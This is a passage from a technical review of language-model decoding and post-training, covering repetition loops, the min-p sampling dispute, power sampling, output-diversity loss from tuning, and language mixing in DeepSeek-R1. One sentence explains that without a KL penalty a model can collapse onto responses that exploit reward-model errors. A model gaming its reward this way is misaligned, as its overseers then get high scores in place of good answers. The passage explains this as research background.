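Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of loop in small Transformers, using the star graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan devised. Suppose five arms lead out from the start node, and the training texts take the correct arm 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. A model that cannot identify the correct arm will spread the 70% evenly, giving each arm 14%. Going back, at 30%, is now the most probable step, so greedy decoding goes back every time. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion. When a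 model works through a real problem, the equivalent of going back would be to restate a known fact, which is easy to predict, while the next useful step is hard to predict.

At a temperature of 1, such a model leaves the start node, but it takes the correct arm only 14% of the time instead of 70%. Raising the temperature therefore breaks the loop but doesn't make up for what the model failed to learn. Similarly, the real student models' loops largely disappear at higher temperatures, but their responses remain longer than the teacher's.

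Some loops have a different cause. On a problem about numbers divisible by 22, the student repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again. Pipis and colleagues traced a similar pattern in their graph task to small errors that persist over time. When several next steps are equally good, a slight error makes the model favour one of them, and the same one each time a similar choice comes up. Greedy decoding then picks that step every time.

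Model providers have responded mainly with advice on settings. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), they usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

### The dispute over min-p

High temperatures bring back the opposite problem, and Nguyen and colleagues claim that min-p has its largest advantage at these temperatures. In one of their examples, the model predicts the word after "refraction, reflection and dispersion of" in a sentence explaining what causes a rainbow. It gives "light" a probability of 98.3%, which a temperature of 3 reduces to 34.4%. Nucleus sampling still allows "water" and "moisture" at that temperature. Min-p removes both and raises "light" to 80.9%, leaving "sunlight" as the only alternative.

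They tested the rules on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the percentages of correct answers for Mistral 7B, a small open model:

| Temperature | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, nucleus | 29.0 | 25.0 | 24.8 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| GPQA, min-p | 29.2 | 25.9 | 28.1 | 26.3 | 24.6 |
| GSM8K, nucleus | 36.1 | 27.7 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
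| GSM8K, min-p | 35.2 | 30.9 | 18.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 |

Min-p and nucleus sampling both scored best on GPQA at a temperature of 0.7, where the difference between them was within the margin of error. Min-p scored much higher than nucleus sampling at high temperatures. At a temperature of 3, min-p still produced output in the form of an answer and nucleus sampling did not, but min-p's answers were no better than guesses, which would score 25% because each question has four options.

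Nguyen and colleagues also reported that human raters preferred min-p for both quality and diversity. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the ratings in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*. They found that the original paper had left out the scores for plain temperature sampling, which were a third of the total. It had also pooled every setting into one statistical test, including one where a badly chosen threshold weakened nucleus sampling. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate comparisons, covering quality and diversity at three temperatures against two rival rules. Min-p was significantly better in five of them. After a correction for the number of tests, it was significantly better only in quality at a temperature of 3, against plain temperature sampling.

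Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models on GSM8K, each in a base and a tuned version, at 31 temperatures and with six settings for each truncation rule. Trying more settings for a rule tends to raise its best score, so they compared the rules after equal numbers of attempts. Min-p was then largely indistinguishable from the others. When Nguyen and colleagues objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with a different format, and min-p did better than the other rules for two of 12 models. They also found that in a comparison judged by a language model, the original min-p paper had reported the higher of two scores for min-p and the lower of two for nucleus sampling. Nguyen and colleagues withdrew a claim that 54,000 software repositories used min-p, since the count came from a text search with many false matches.

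A new human study by Nguyen and colleagues did not settle the matter. Schaeffer and colleagues read its results as showing that min-p led only at settings where it scored lower than it did at others. The latest version of the min-p paper still makes its main claims, and defends comparing rules at the same temperature because users often choose a temperature first. That comparison is useful to someone who has a reason to run a model at a temperature of 2 or 3, but it gives no reason to switch rules at ordinary temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that all the rules perform about equally well with equal tuning, but they say this needs more research, and their own conclusions rest mostly on one paper's data. *Top-H Decoding*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, treats min-p as the state of the art and claims to beat it by up to 25.63% on creative writing, though this is less of an advance than it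 seems if min-p is no better than the older rules.

### Sharpening whole texts

Every rule so far except beam search chooses a token from the probabilities at the current step alone. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, point out that this makes low temperature different from what many people assume. Raising each token's probability to a power α, which is a temperature of 1/α, is not the same as raising the probability of each whole text to that power. The second operation gives the power distribution:

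P_pow(x) = P(x)^α / Σ P(x′)^α

where x is a complete text and the sum runs over all possible texts.

In the two-token example, a temperature of 1/2 squares and rescales the first token's probabilities, so b gets 0.36 / (0.16 + 0.36), or 69%. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives 0.16 for the one that begins with a and 0.04 for each of the three that begin with b, so a gets 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.12), or 57%. The low temperature makes the most probable text rarer here, reducing its frequency from 40% under plain sampling to 31%.

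Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, express the difference as one extra factor for each token:

P_pow(w | text so far) ∝ P(w | text so far)^α × ζ(w)

Here ζ(w) is calculated by raising the probability of each possible continuation after w to the power α and adding the results. In the example, ζ is 1 for a, which has a single certain continuation, and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for b, which has three equally likely ones. Multiplying 0.16 by 1 and 0.36 by 1/3 gives back 0.16 and 0.12. The logarithm of ζ has the same role as V in the equation of Blondel and colleagues, carrying information about later tokens back to the current choice. When α is 1, ζ equals 1 for every token, so plain sampling needs no correction.

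Computing ζ exactly would mean adding up every possible continuation. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a method from the 1950s for sampling from a distribution when only the ratios between its probabilities are known. Their version works as follows:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
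3. The program accepts the new version x′ in place of the old version x with probability min(1, [P(x′)^α / P(x)^α] × [Q(x | x′) / Q(x′ | x)]), where Q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x.
4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block and the process repeats on the longer text.

The unknown sum in the power distribution cancels out of the ratio in step 3. In the two-token example, suppose α is 2 and each attempt rewrites the whole text by plain sampling. Moving from a text with probability 0.20 to the one with 0.40 gives a ratio of (0.16 / 0.04) × (0.20 / 0.40) = 2, so the program always accepts. The reverse move gives 1/2, so the program accepts it half the time. Over many attempts, the text beginning with a is the current one 57% of the time, which matches its probability under the power distribution.

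Karan and Du set α to 4 and compared the method with copies of the same models trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common algorithm for outcome-based reinforcement learning. MATH500 contains competition mathematics and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The scores are percentages of problems solved with a single response.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
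| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Plain sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Plain sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
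| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four points of reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming, which the reinforcement learning had not covered. Its largest lead, nearly 60 points for Phi-3.5-mini on HumanEval, is weak evidence of power sampling's strength, because reinforcement learning had made that model worse at programming. Low temperature alone also accounts for much of the improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, it contributed 19 of the 25 points, and sharpening whole texts added the other six.

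Those six points still matter for explaining what produces coherence. Plain, low-temperature and power sampling all use the same network, but only power sampling makes the choice of an early token depend on the text that follows it. A decoding rule can therefore add sensitivity to later text without changing the model. This weakens one inference in favour of the goal account. If the opening steps of an answer suit its ending, the network may have represented that ending in advance, or a program outside the network may have discarded openings that led to improbable endings.

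Power sampling also has no access to the correct answer. It favours texts to which the model already assigns high probability, so it helps when the probable solutions are correct. If a model's most probable working for the birdseed problem counted 29 days in February, power sampling would make that mistake more common.

Power sampling also has a target close to beam search's. As α grows, the power distribution concentrates on the single most probable text, the kind of text that became repetitive loops with GPT-2. Karan and Du accept that maximising probability is not necessarily best for reasoning, and they got their best MATH500 results at an intermediate value, α = 4. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests scored by another model, power sampling beat plain sampling for all three models. But Karan and Du did not test long stories, where repetition would be most likely to show.

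### Making power sampling cheaper

Karan and Du estimate that all this rewriting makes their method generate about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling on MATH500. Ji and colleagues replace the rewriting with a direct estimate of ζ. At each step, the model generates eight short trial continuations for each of the eight most probable candidates. For each candidate, the program raises the continuations' probabilities to the power α − 1 and averages the results. A statistical correction then removes most of the bias from using so few trials. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22, and the score rose from 74.8% to 75.8%.

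Majority voting, a much simpler method, did better on that test. Taking the most common of 16 answers from the same model scored 78.9%, slightly above reinforcement learning at 78.5%. However, majority voting requires answers that a program can compare, and the method of Ji and colleagues scored higher on HumanEval and GPQA.

In another paper called *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) kept the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm but changed how it picks the position to rewrite from. A proof may depend on an early choice between two strategies, and a position picked at random will usually fall after that choice, so most rewrites only alter details. Their version favours positions where the entropy of the next token has just jumped. As a check, they had a model rewrite its solutions 16 times from each of several positions. Where entropy had jumped most, 63% of the answers were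 distinct, compared with 47% where it had jumped least.

Their version beat Karan and Du's on every model and benchmark they tried. Both methods use many more tokens than ordinary sampling, so they also compared their version with generating separate answers, using roughly the same number of tokens in total, and keeping the most probable one. Their version did better in all six comparisons when those answers were sampled at the ordinary temperature, and in five of six when they were sampled at low temperature.

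The original method did less well in their rerun. It still beat low temperature on MATH500 for all five models, by two to five points, but on GPQA it did so for only one. These studies used GPQA's hardest subset, which has only 198 questions, so the original gain of 3.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B came to about seven questions. The evidence that sharpening whole texts works better than sharpening tokens is therefore fairly good for mathematics and weak for science questions.

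The gains also shrink when training has already sharpened the model. Ji and colleagues applied their method to a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, and its MATH500 score rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%. Lowering the temperature reduced the score to 41.2%. Decoding settings have little effect on chat models for a related reason. Tuning leaves these models with few plausible tokens at each step.

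## Instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning and preference training both narrow a model's output to fewer plausible tokens, but only preference training has an objective that scores one good answer above another. Researchers disagree about whether coherent writing requires this narrowing or whether the narrowing is a by-product of the training.

### Two objectives

Instruction tuning keeps the next-token loss of pretraining and changes only the data. If a tenth of the example answers open with a joke, a model minimizes the loss by opening with a joke a tenth of the time. The loss does not depend on which answer is better, so any gain in coherence has to come from the examples.

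Preference training scores complete responses. In the classic form of RLHF, a second network called the reward model learns from human comparisons to give each response y a number R(y). The language model then writes responses, receives their scores and adjusts its probabilities to raise the average. Developers subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model they started from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the reason: the reward model makes errors, and without the penalty the language model can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses that exploit them. The quantity to maximise is

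E[R(y)] − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The KL divergence, Σ p(y) log (p(y) / p_ref(y)), is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to outputs and grows as their distributions move apart. The constant β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible solution with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives

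R(y) − β × (log (p(y) / p_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

and solving for p(y) gives

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. If one response has a reward 2 higher than another, the odds in its favour increase by a factor of e² (about 7) when β is 1, and e²⁰ (about 5 × 10⁸) when β is 0.1.

Suppose a prompt has only four possible answers, three of them clear and one muddled:

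| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clear | 40% | 1.0 | 38% | 6% |
| B, clear | 30% | 1.2 | 35% | 33% |
| C, clear | 20% | 1.3 | 26% | 61% |
| D, muddled | 10% | −1.0 | 1% | about 0% |

At β = 1, training nearly eliminates the muddled answer, D, and barely changes the relative probabilities of the others. At β = 0.1, it also reorders the clear answers, although their rewards hardly differ. The effective number of answers, calculated from the entropy, is 3.6 before training, 3.1 at β = 1 and 2.3 at β = 0.1. Removing D alone would have left 2.9, so the further drop from 2.9 to 2.3 has nothing to do with coherence. At β = 0.01, answer C would have more than 99.9% of the probability.

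*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal model does too, so in theory the collapse is never complete. In practice, a response with a probability of one in 500 million will almost never appear. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which always favours the best-scoring outcome. The penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it, so developers have to set β carefully.

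In practice, preference training can also produce a model that is narrower than the optimum. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising KL(p ‖ p*), the divergence of the model p from the optimum p*. If the optimum gives two answers 50% probability each and the model always produces the same one, this divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. The next-token loss used in instruction tuning measures the divergence in the other direction, KL(p* ‖ p), which would be infinite. Instruction tuning therefore heavily penalises a model for leaving out a kind of answer that its data contains, while preference training penalises such omissions much less.

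Preference training can directly improve coherence in one way. Because the reward covers the whole response, the equation of Blondel and colleagues applies, and at the optimum the probability of an opening token reflects the rewards of the endings it can lead to. An opening token that tends to lead to incoherent endings therefore becomes less likely.

### Measuring the narrowing

The branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, is one way to compare base and tuned models. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues draw 50 outputs for each prompt at a temperature of 1, using nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. For short outputs, they average the entropy across steps and take the exponential. For longer ones, they replace the average entropy with the average negative log probability of the sampled tokens, which takes much less computation and converges to the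 same value as the text grows. For example, four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 1 and 0.8 have an average negative log probability of 0.26, which corresponds to a branching factor of about 1.3.

One study compared base and tuned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 on exam questions, news articles, stories, writing with banned words, and prompts made of random characters. Tuning reduced the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens, by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of a response the reduction was often about tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. Ten steps with 12 options each allow about 6 × 10¹⁰ continuations, while ten steps with 1.2 options allow about six. Tuning had a larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt. More detail did not reliably narrow the output. For example, a longer list of banned words widened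 it.

The absolute values are probably too low. The estimate rises with the number of samples, and with a nucleus threshold of 0.9, any step where one token has at least 90% of the probability counts as having a single option. Comparisons between model families are also unreliable because they split text into tokens differently. The ratio between a base model's value and that of its tuned version is more reliable.

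An average branching factor also does not show at which steps the choices occur. Yang and colleagues compare two trees, each two steps deep. In one tree, both steps offer two equally likely tokens. In the other, the first step offers four tokens and the second step only one. Both trees contain four texts and have a branching factor of 2, but the second is more like a writer who chooses one of four plans and then carries it out. The branching factor also does not measure differences in meaning. Two near-synonyms with equal probabilities count as two options even if the texts that follow are nearly identical.

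The low branching factor helps to explain why decoding settings matter less after tuning. Yang and colleagues gave models science and engineering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, and compared a cautious setting with plain sampling:

| Model | Temperature 0.6, nucleus 0.9 | Plain sampling | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 78.0% | 63.5% | 19% |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 78.5% | 75.9% | 3% |
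| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 54.0% | 37.0% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 63.0% | 50.5% | 20% |

The reported loss for tuned models is typically below 10%, but it was twice that for the small tuned Llama. Tuning made both models less sensitive to the settings, but it nearly eliminated that sensitivity only in the large one.

### Why certainty grows along the text

In base and tuned models alike, the branching factor usually falls as a response gets longer, apparently just because the model conditions on its own output. Yang and colleagues raise the possibility that the model is carrying out a plan, but their experiments suggest the simpler explanation. The branching factor also falls after prompts of random characters, which contain nothing to plan from. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's text with random tokens and let it continue, the branching factor jumped and then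 generally fell again.

This seems to conflict with Braverman and colleagues' finding that entropy rises with position. The decoding rule is a likely reason. Text sampled from the full distribution contains some improbable tokens that nucleus sampling would discard, and unexpected context raised the branching factor in these experiments.

Unexpected events have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partly completed plan and a message from the environment. The branching factor was higher when the message invalidated part of the plan than when it reported normal progress, but the difference was smaller in heavily tuned models. This could mean that heavily tuned models settle on a new plan sooner or that they give less weight to the message, and we can't tell which from the branching factor.

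Yang and colleagues also argue that tuned models become locked into a trajectory. They took answers from a reasoning model and regenerated the rest from either the 25th or the 200th token, and performance was worse from the later position. But a new continuation is drawn from the same probabilities as the one it replaces, so a single answer should on average be correct just as often. Late regeneration does make the answers more alike, which reduces the benefit of a majority vote. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a dissertation that includes this research, describes a comparison of this kind using majority votes, in which early branching scored better. That result supports the claim that late regeneration reduces variety more than the claim that late changes harm the reasoning.

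### A few words can narrow a base model

Tuning could create narrow distributions that the base model lacked, or steer the model towards ones it already had. Yang and colleagues tested these possibilities with nudging, a method Fei and colleagues introduced in 2024. The base model, Llama 3 70B, generated most of each response. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, a much smaller tuned model, Llama 3 8B, supplied one word, and the base model continued.

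Most of the supplied words came early in the response. The branching factor then dropped quickly on a set of general requests and more slowly, but still by a lot, on exam questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin with words such as "Sure", and that the rest of the response follows patterns of helpful answers the base model had already learned. This is plausible because a base model was trained on many answers to questions and may need only a cue to produce one.

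The small model intervened exactly where the base model was uncertain, so nudging directly removed some of the widest branching points. That could explain part of the drop. The exam questions also suggest that a few opening words are not always enough.

### Which stage removes the diversity

Most developers release only a base model and a finished chat model, which makes it hard to attribute the narrowing to one stage. OLMo's developers also publish the intermediate versions. The OLMo models went through instruction tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that uses pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

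Yang and colleagues found that, on story writing, instruction tuning reduced the branching factor of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. DPO had the larger effect on the 13-billion-parameter model, with a reduction of 25.6% compared with 14.9% for instruction tuning. In another set of models, instruction tuning lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training with either DPO or PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm of classic RLHF, lowered it only to 2.17. A version of DPO that repeatedly gathers new preferences about the model's latest responses preserved more breadth.

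*Mind the Gap* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025) compared finished stories instead of token probabilities. It used 53 writing prompts from an online forum, each with 50 human-written stories that predate the widespread use of chatbots. Five base models and their tuned versions each wrote 50 stories per prompt, starting each story from the first 20 tokens of a human one. One measure was the Vendi score, which gives the effective number of different texts in a set. It ranges from 1 if all 50 stories are identical to 50 if they have nothing in common. Tuning reduced diversity in both wording and content in all five models, and formatting the prompt as a chat usually reduced it further.

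Peeperkorn and colleagues also represented each story as a point in a space of meanings and drew one region around the human stories and another around the machine stories. Precision is the share of machine stories inside the human region, and recall is the share of human stories inside the machine region. Tuning raised precision and lowered recall, so the stories became more typical of human writing but covered less of its range. In OLMo and OLMo 2, DPO caused the largest loss of recall, and the final stage, outcome-based reinforcement learning, had little effect.

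For OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, the two studies thus attribute the loss of diversity to different stages, perhaps because they measure diversity differently. Instruction tuning can teach a standard phrasing, which lowers the number of plausible tokens at each step, without making the stories similar in content. DPO can favour one kind of plot while barely changing the number of plausible tokens. Neither study tested this explanation.

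*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) suggests that no single stage is always responsible for the loss of diversity. It follows two model lines, Think models, which reason at length, and Instruct models, which answer directly, through the same three stages. When diversity was measured by similarity of meaning, the Think line lost most of its diversity in instruction tuning and the Instruct line in DPO. The Think models had little diversity left for DPO to remove, and DPO slightly increased their diversity on three mathematics and programming tasks. A third line, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average over 15 tasks.

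As that last figure shows, training on a reward doesn't have to reduce diversity much, but it can. In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because the reward concentrated probability on the most common correct method. The size of the loss seems to depend on the data, the task and the model each stage starts from.

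### Anchor spans

Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of what narrowed output looks like in *Predicting vs. Acting*. They drew 100 responses to each of 80 short prompts from base models and from models tuned with RLHF, mainly of the Llama 2 generation. They aligned each set of 100 responses with MAFFT, a program biologists use to align genetic sequences, to find what they call anchor spans, which are passages of at least 30 characters that occur at the same point in at least a fifth of the responses.

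Li and colleagues asked the base and tuned models about the main differences between Python and JavaScript. The tuned model's responses shared several long spans of text, called anchor spans, in a fixed order with varying text in between. The base model's responses had no such shared structure. The researchers had restricted the base model's nucleus sampling more tightly so that both models used roughly the same overall variety of short word sequences. For an average prompt, the most common ten-word sequence still appeared in 60% of the tuned model's responses. The overlap was greatest at the beginning and end of the responses.

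Li and colleagues found that the same tuned models predicted human text worse than their base models did. This was true for web pages, scientific papers, news, encyclopedia articles and chat data of the kind used in tuning. When the researchers trained both kinds of model further on text from each source, the tuned models still did not catch up. The tuned models were very confident on their own output, giving the most probable token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models. On human text, the tuned models were, if anything, slightly less certain than the base models.

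Li and colleagues call the anchor spans an implicit blueprint. Testing whether a tuned model represents the later spans while it writes the earlier ones requires examining the model's internals, because the same spans would appear in the output if each one simply made the next likely.

### Does coherent writing need the narrowing?

Li and colleagues go further and argue that narrowing is probably unavoidable for a model that writes long, coherent responses. Planning the start of a response is useful only if it affects the later text, but a base model's continuations are highly variable, and one incoherent token can send it off course. A model can avoid this by keeping to passages from which it can predict its own continuation. On this view, a model of fixed capacity has to trade some of its ability to predict everyone's text for the ability to write long, coherent responses.

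This argument is partly right, because without some narrowing, base models often don't write the right kind of text. Peeperkorn and colleagues had to supply the first 20 tokens of a human story because base models otherwise often produced repetitive text or something other than a story. Li and colleagues found that tuned models were better at predicting their own text than equally diverse base models, so repetition doesn't fully explain the tuned models' confidence.

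But coherence within a text is different from similarity between texts. The 50 people who answered one writing prompt wrote 50 different stories, and each could keep to its own plot. For a story to be coherent, its later sentences have to fit its earlier ones, but its opening can differ from every other story's. In Yang and colleagues' example, the tree with four possible first tokens and no further choices produces four different texts that all meet this requirement. Tuning narrows the output most at the first few positions, where there is hardly any earlier text to contradict. Narrowing there can help the model respond to a question with an answer, but it doesn't have to choose the same words each time to do that.

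The reward could also explain much of the narrowing. In the four-answer example, a small β reduced the variety among answers that were all clear. Human raters may slightly prefer one familiar format, and the exponential turns that preference into a large difference in probability. The demands of a long argument or plot also do not easily explain the tenfold narrowing that Yang and colleagues found on prompts of random characters.

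Reward can't fully explain the narrowing either, because instruction tuning uses no reward and in several models it narrowed the output more than preference training did. This may be because its example answers are more uniform than web text. The evidence therefore better supports describing narrowing as a side effect of training than as a side effect of reward alone.

A more direct test is to restore some diversity and see whether quality suffers. Peeperkorn and colleagues do this with conformative decoding, which combines the tuned model's probabilities with those of its base model at each step:

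log p(w) = γ × log p_tuned(w) + (1 − γ) × log p_base(w)

The program then rescales the results to add up to one. It considers only the tokens that nucleus sampling from the tuned model keeps at a threshold of 0.95. γ is set to 0.5, so if the tuned model assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two names for a character, and the base model assigns 50% to each, the combined probabilities are 75% and 25%.

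Diversity for a given prompt increased in four of the five models. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which had lost the least diversity during tuning. Precision stayed the same or improved slightly. Yang's dissertation describes a related system that switches between a base model and its tuned version from token to token. This system achieved a better combination of diversity and quality than adjusting a single model's settings.

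These results are evidence against the idea that every loss of variety improves coherence. They don't show how much variety a model could regain, because conformative decoding still relies on the tuned model to exclude bad tokens, and the gains were modest. Precision also measures resemblance to human stories in general, so a story with a contradictory plot could score well. The stories were at most 500 tokens long.

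Jelassi and colleagues used energy-based fine-tuning to improve a model's predictions of held-out text and increase the number of programming problems it solved. This makes a fundamental trade-off between predicting and writing less likely, although the result covers short programs and provides little evidence about essays.

### Are tuned models more coherent?

In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) compared ten instruction-tuned versions of Meta's original LLaMA with the 7-billion-parameter base model. They measured consistency directly, by checking whether small changes to the input altered the models' predictions and internal representations. The tuned models were more consistent in almost every comparison, including on questions of fact.

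*Mind the instructions* (2023) had found a similar pattern by asking models to judge whether one statement follows from another, using 15 differently worded instructions. Agreement between the answers increased with model size and was generally higher after instruction tuning. However, two groups of instructions both produced accurate answers but very different predictions, which means that a model can be equally accurate under different instructions while getting different questions right.

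Both studies compare answers to separate prompts, so they measure something similar to stability across samples, not whether the sentences within one answer fit together. Narrowing alone could also raise these scores, since a model that answered "yes" to everything would be perfectly consistent.

*Instruction tuning modulates discourse biases in language models* (Kankowski, Solstad and colleagues, 2025) is closer to discourse coherence. It uses a well-known pattern in how people continue sentences. After "Mary fascinated Peter because", people usually go on to say something about Mary, and after "Mary fascinated Peter and so", something about Peter. With "admired", the pattern is reversed. A writer who follows this pattern is using the meaning of the verb to connect two clauses.

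Kankowski and colleagues tested four pairs of base and tuned models in German, using 38 verbs. For each verb, they measured how often the continuation referred to the subject after "because" and after "and so". In human continuations, verbs with more references to the subject after "because" had fewer after "and so", with a correlation of −0.94 between the two frequencies.

| Model | Base | Tuned |
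|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.09 | −0.72 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | −0.08 | −0.74 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12 billion | −0.73 | −0.92 |

Tuning brought every model except the smallest much closer to the human pattern. Mistral NeMo was already fairly close as a base model, but a different developer trained it on different data, so its lead may not be due to size.

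In the second experiment, the models continued sentences such as "Mary admired Peter" followed only by a comma. People gave an explanation 81% of the time. The base models did so 15–17% of the time and often continued with "while", "but" or "and" instead. Three of the tuned models gave explanations 41–93% of the time, but the smallest did so only 12% of the time. In most models the increase was limited to verbs like "admire". Only the tuned Mistral NeMo gave mostly explanations for both types of verb, and its 93% rate was higher than that of people.

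Kankowski and colleagues conclude that a model must learn what the verbs imply during pretraining before tuning can strengthen the effect. Consistent with this, tuning had very different effects on base models that gave explanations at nearly the same rate. Their conclusion resembles Yang and colleagues' view that tuning draws out what the base model already contains.

More explanations do not necessarily make a text more coherent. "Mary admired Peter, while Anna ignored him" is coherent without giving a reason, and a model that explained every statement would be tedious to read. The tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters used only three kinds of connection between clauses, so part of the improvement may be another case of narrowing. The comparison is also weakened because only the tuned models were instructed to continue the sentence, and because the researchers discarded the 8% to 51% of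 each model's continuations that they could not classify automatically.

These experiments concern the link between one clause and the next. The contradictions in *Lost in Stories* involved facts the model had established much earlier in a long narrative. Giving reasons more often would not obviously prevent such contradictions.

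## How training affects whether readers can follow the output

Preference training tends to make text readable, because people rarely rate a muddled answer highly. Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a correct answer without anyone reading the text before it, so that text can take any form. Many reasoning models go through both kinds of training, so the readability of their output depends partly on which parts of a response each reward covers.

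### Rewarding only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes an almost pure case of outcome-based training. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without instruction tuning because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It rewarded correct answers and the use of tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. Accuracy on AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but the reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

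The training algorithm, GRPO, shows why nothing prevented this. The model writes 16 responses to each question, and the algorithm converts the reward r of each response into an advantage:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the tokens of a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Suppose four of the 16 responses are correct, a correct answer gets a reward of 1, and all 16 use the tags properly. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A correct response that mixes two languages gets the same advantage as a correct one that is easy to follow. If responses that mix languages are correct slightly more often, training makes mixing more common.

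The only other restraint was a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The penalty had a small coefficient, 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the style could keep changing gradually.

### What mixing languages costs and gains

To train the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company first tuned the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a language-consistency reward equal to the share of words in the written reasoning that belong to the target language.

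To test how this reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward, so it did little harm to performance, at least in a model of that size.

GRPO's scaling of rewards may help explain why the language reward reduces performance only slightly. If all 16 responses are correct, and half are entirely in Chinese while half are 10% English, their total rewards are 2.0 and 1.9. Dividing by the standard deviation turns this difference into advantages of +1 and −1. When some responses are wrong, the 0.1 difference is small compared with the 1-point difference for correctness. The language reward can therefore discourage language mixing on problems the model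 already solves and have little influence on those it is still learning to solve. The reward is also a narrow measure of legibility, since a string of unrelated Chinese words would receive the full score.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, traced language mixing through the training stages. They gave related models the MATH500 problems in Chinese and counted how many responses switched between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

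| Model | Latest kind of training | Problems with a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Pretraining | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction and preference | 8.8% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Outcome-based | 77.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Outcome-based | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Instruction and preference | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Outcome-based | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Outcome-based, with language reward | 27.1% |

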